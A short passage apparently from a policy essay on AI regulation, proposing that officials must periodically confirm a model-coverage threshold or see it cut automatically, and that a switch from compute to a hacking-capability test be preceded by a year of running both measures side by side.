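A delegated power would work better with a deadline. The law could require officials to confirm or change the number every year and publish their evidence, and the number would be cut automatically if they did nothing. The formula would then matter only when officials failed to act, so an error in g would do less damage. The automatic cut should be modest, perhaps threefold, because officials might otherwise let it happen to avoid a difficult decision.

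Replacing a metric takes more preparation than changing its threshold. If a regulator switched from compute to a hacking test overnight, nobody would know which models the rule would cover. The regulator could first apply both measures to the same models for a year, much as Ho and colleagues use models evaluated on both old and new tests to link the two. Developers would see how their models fared under the new measure, and officials would learn which models the old one had missed.
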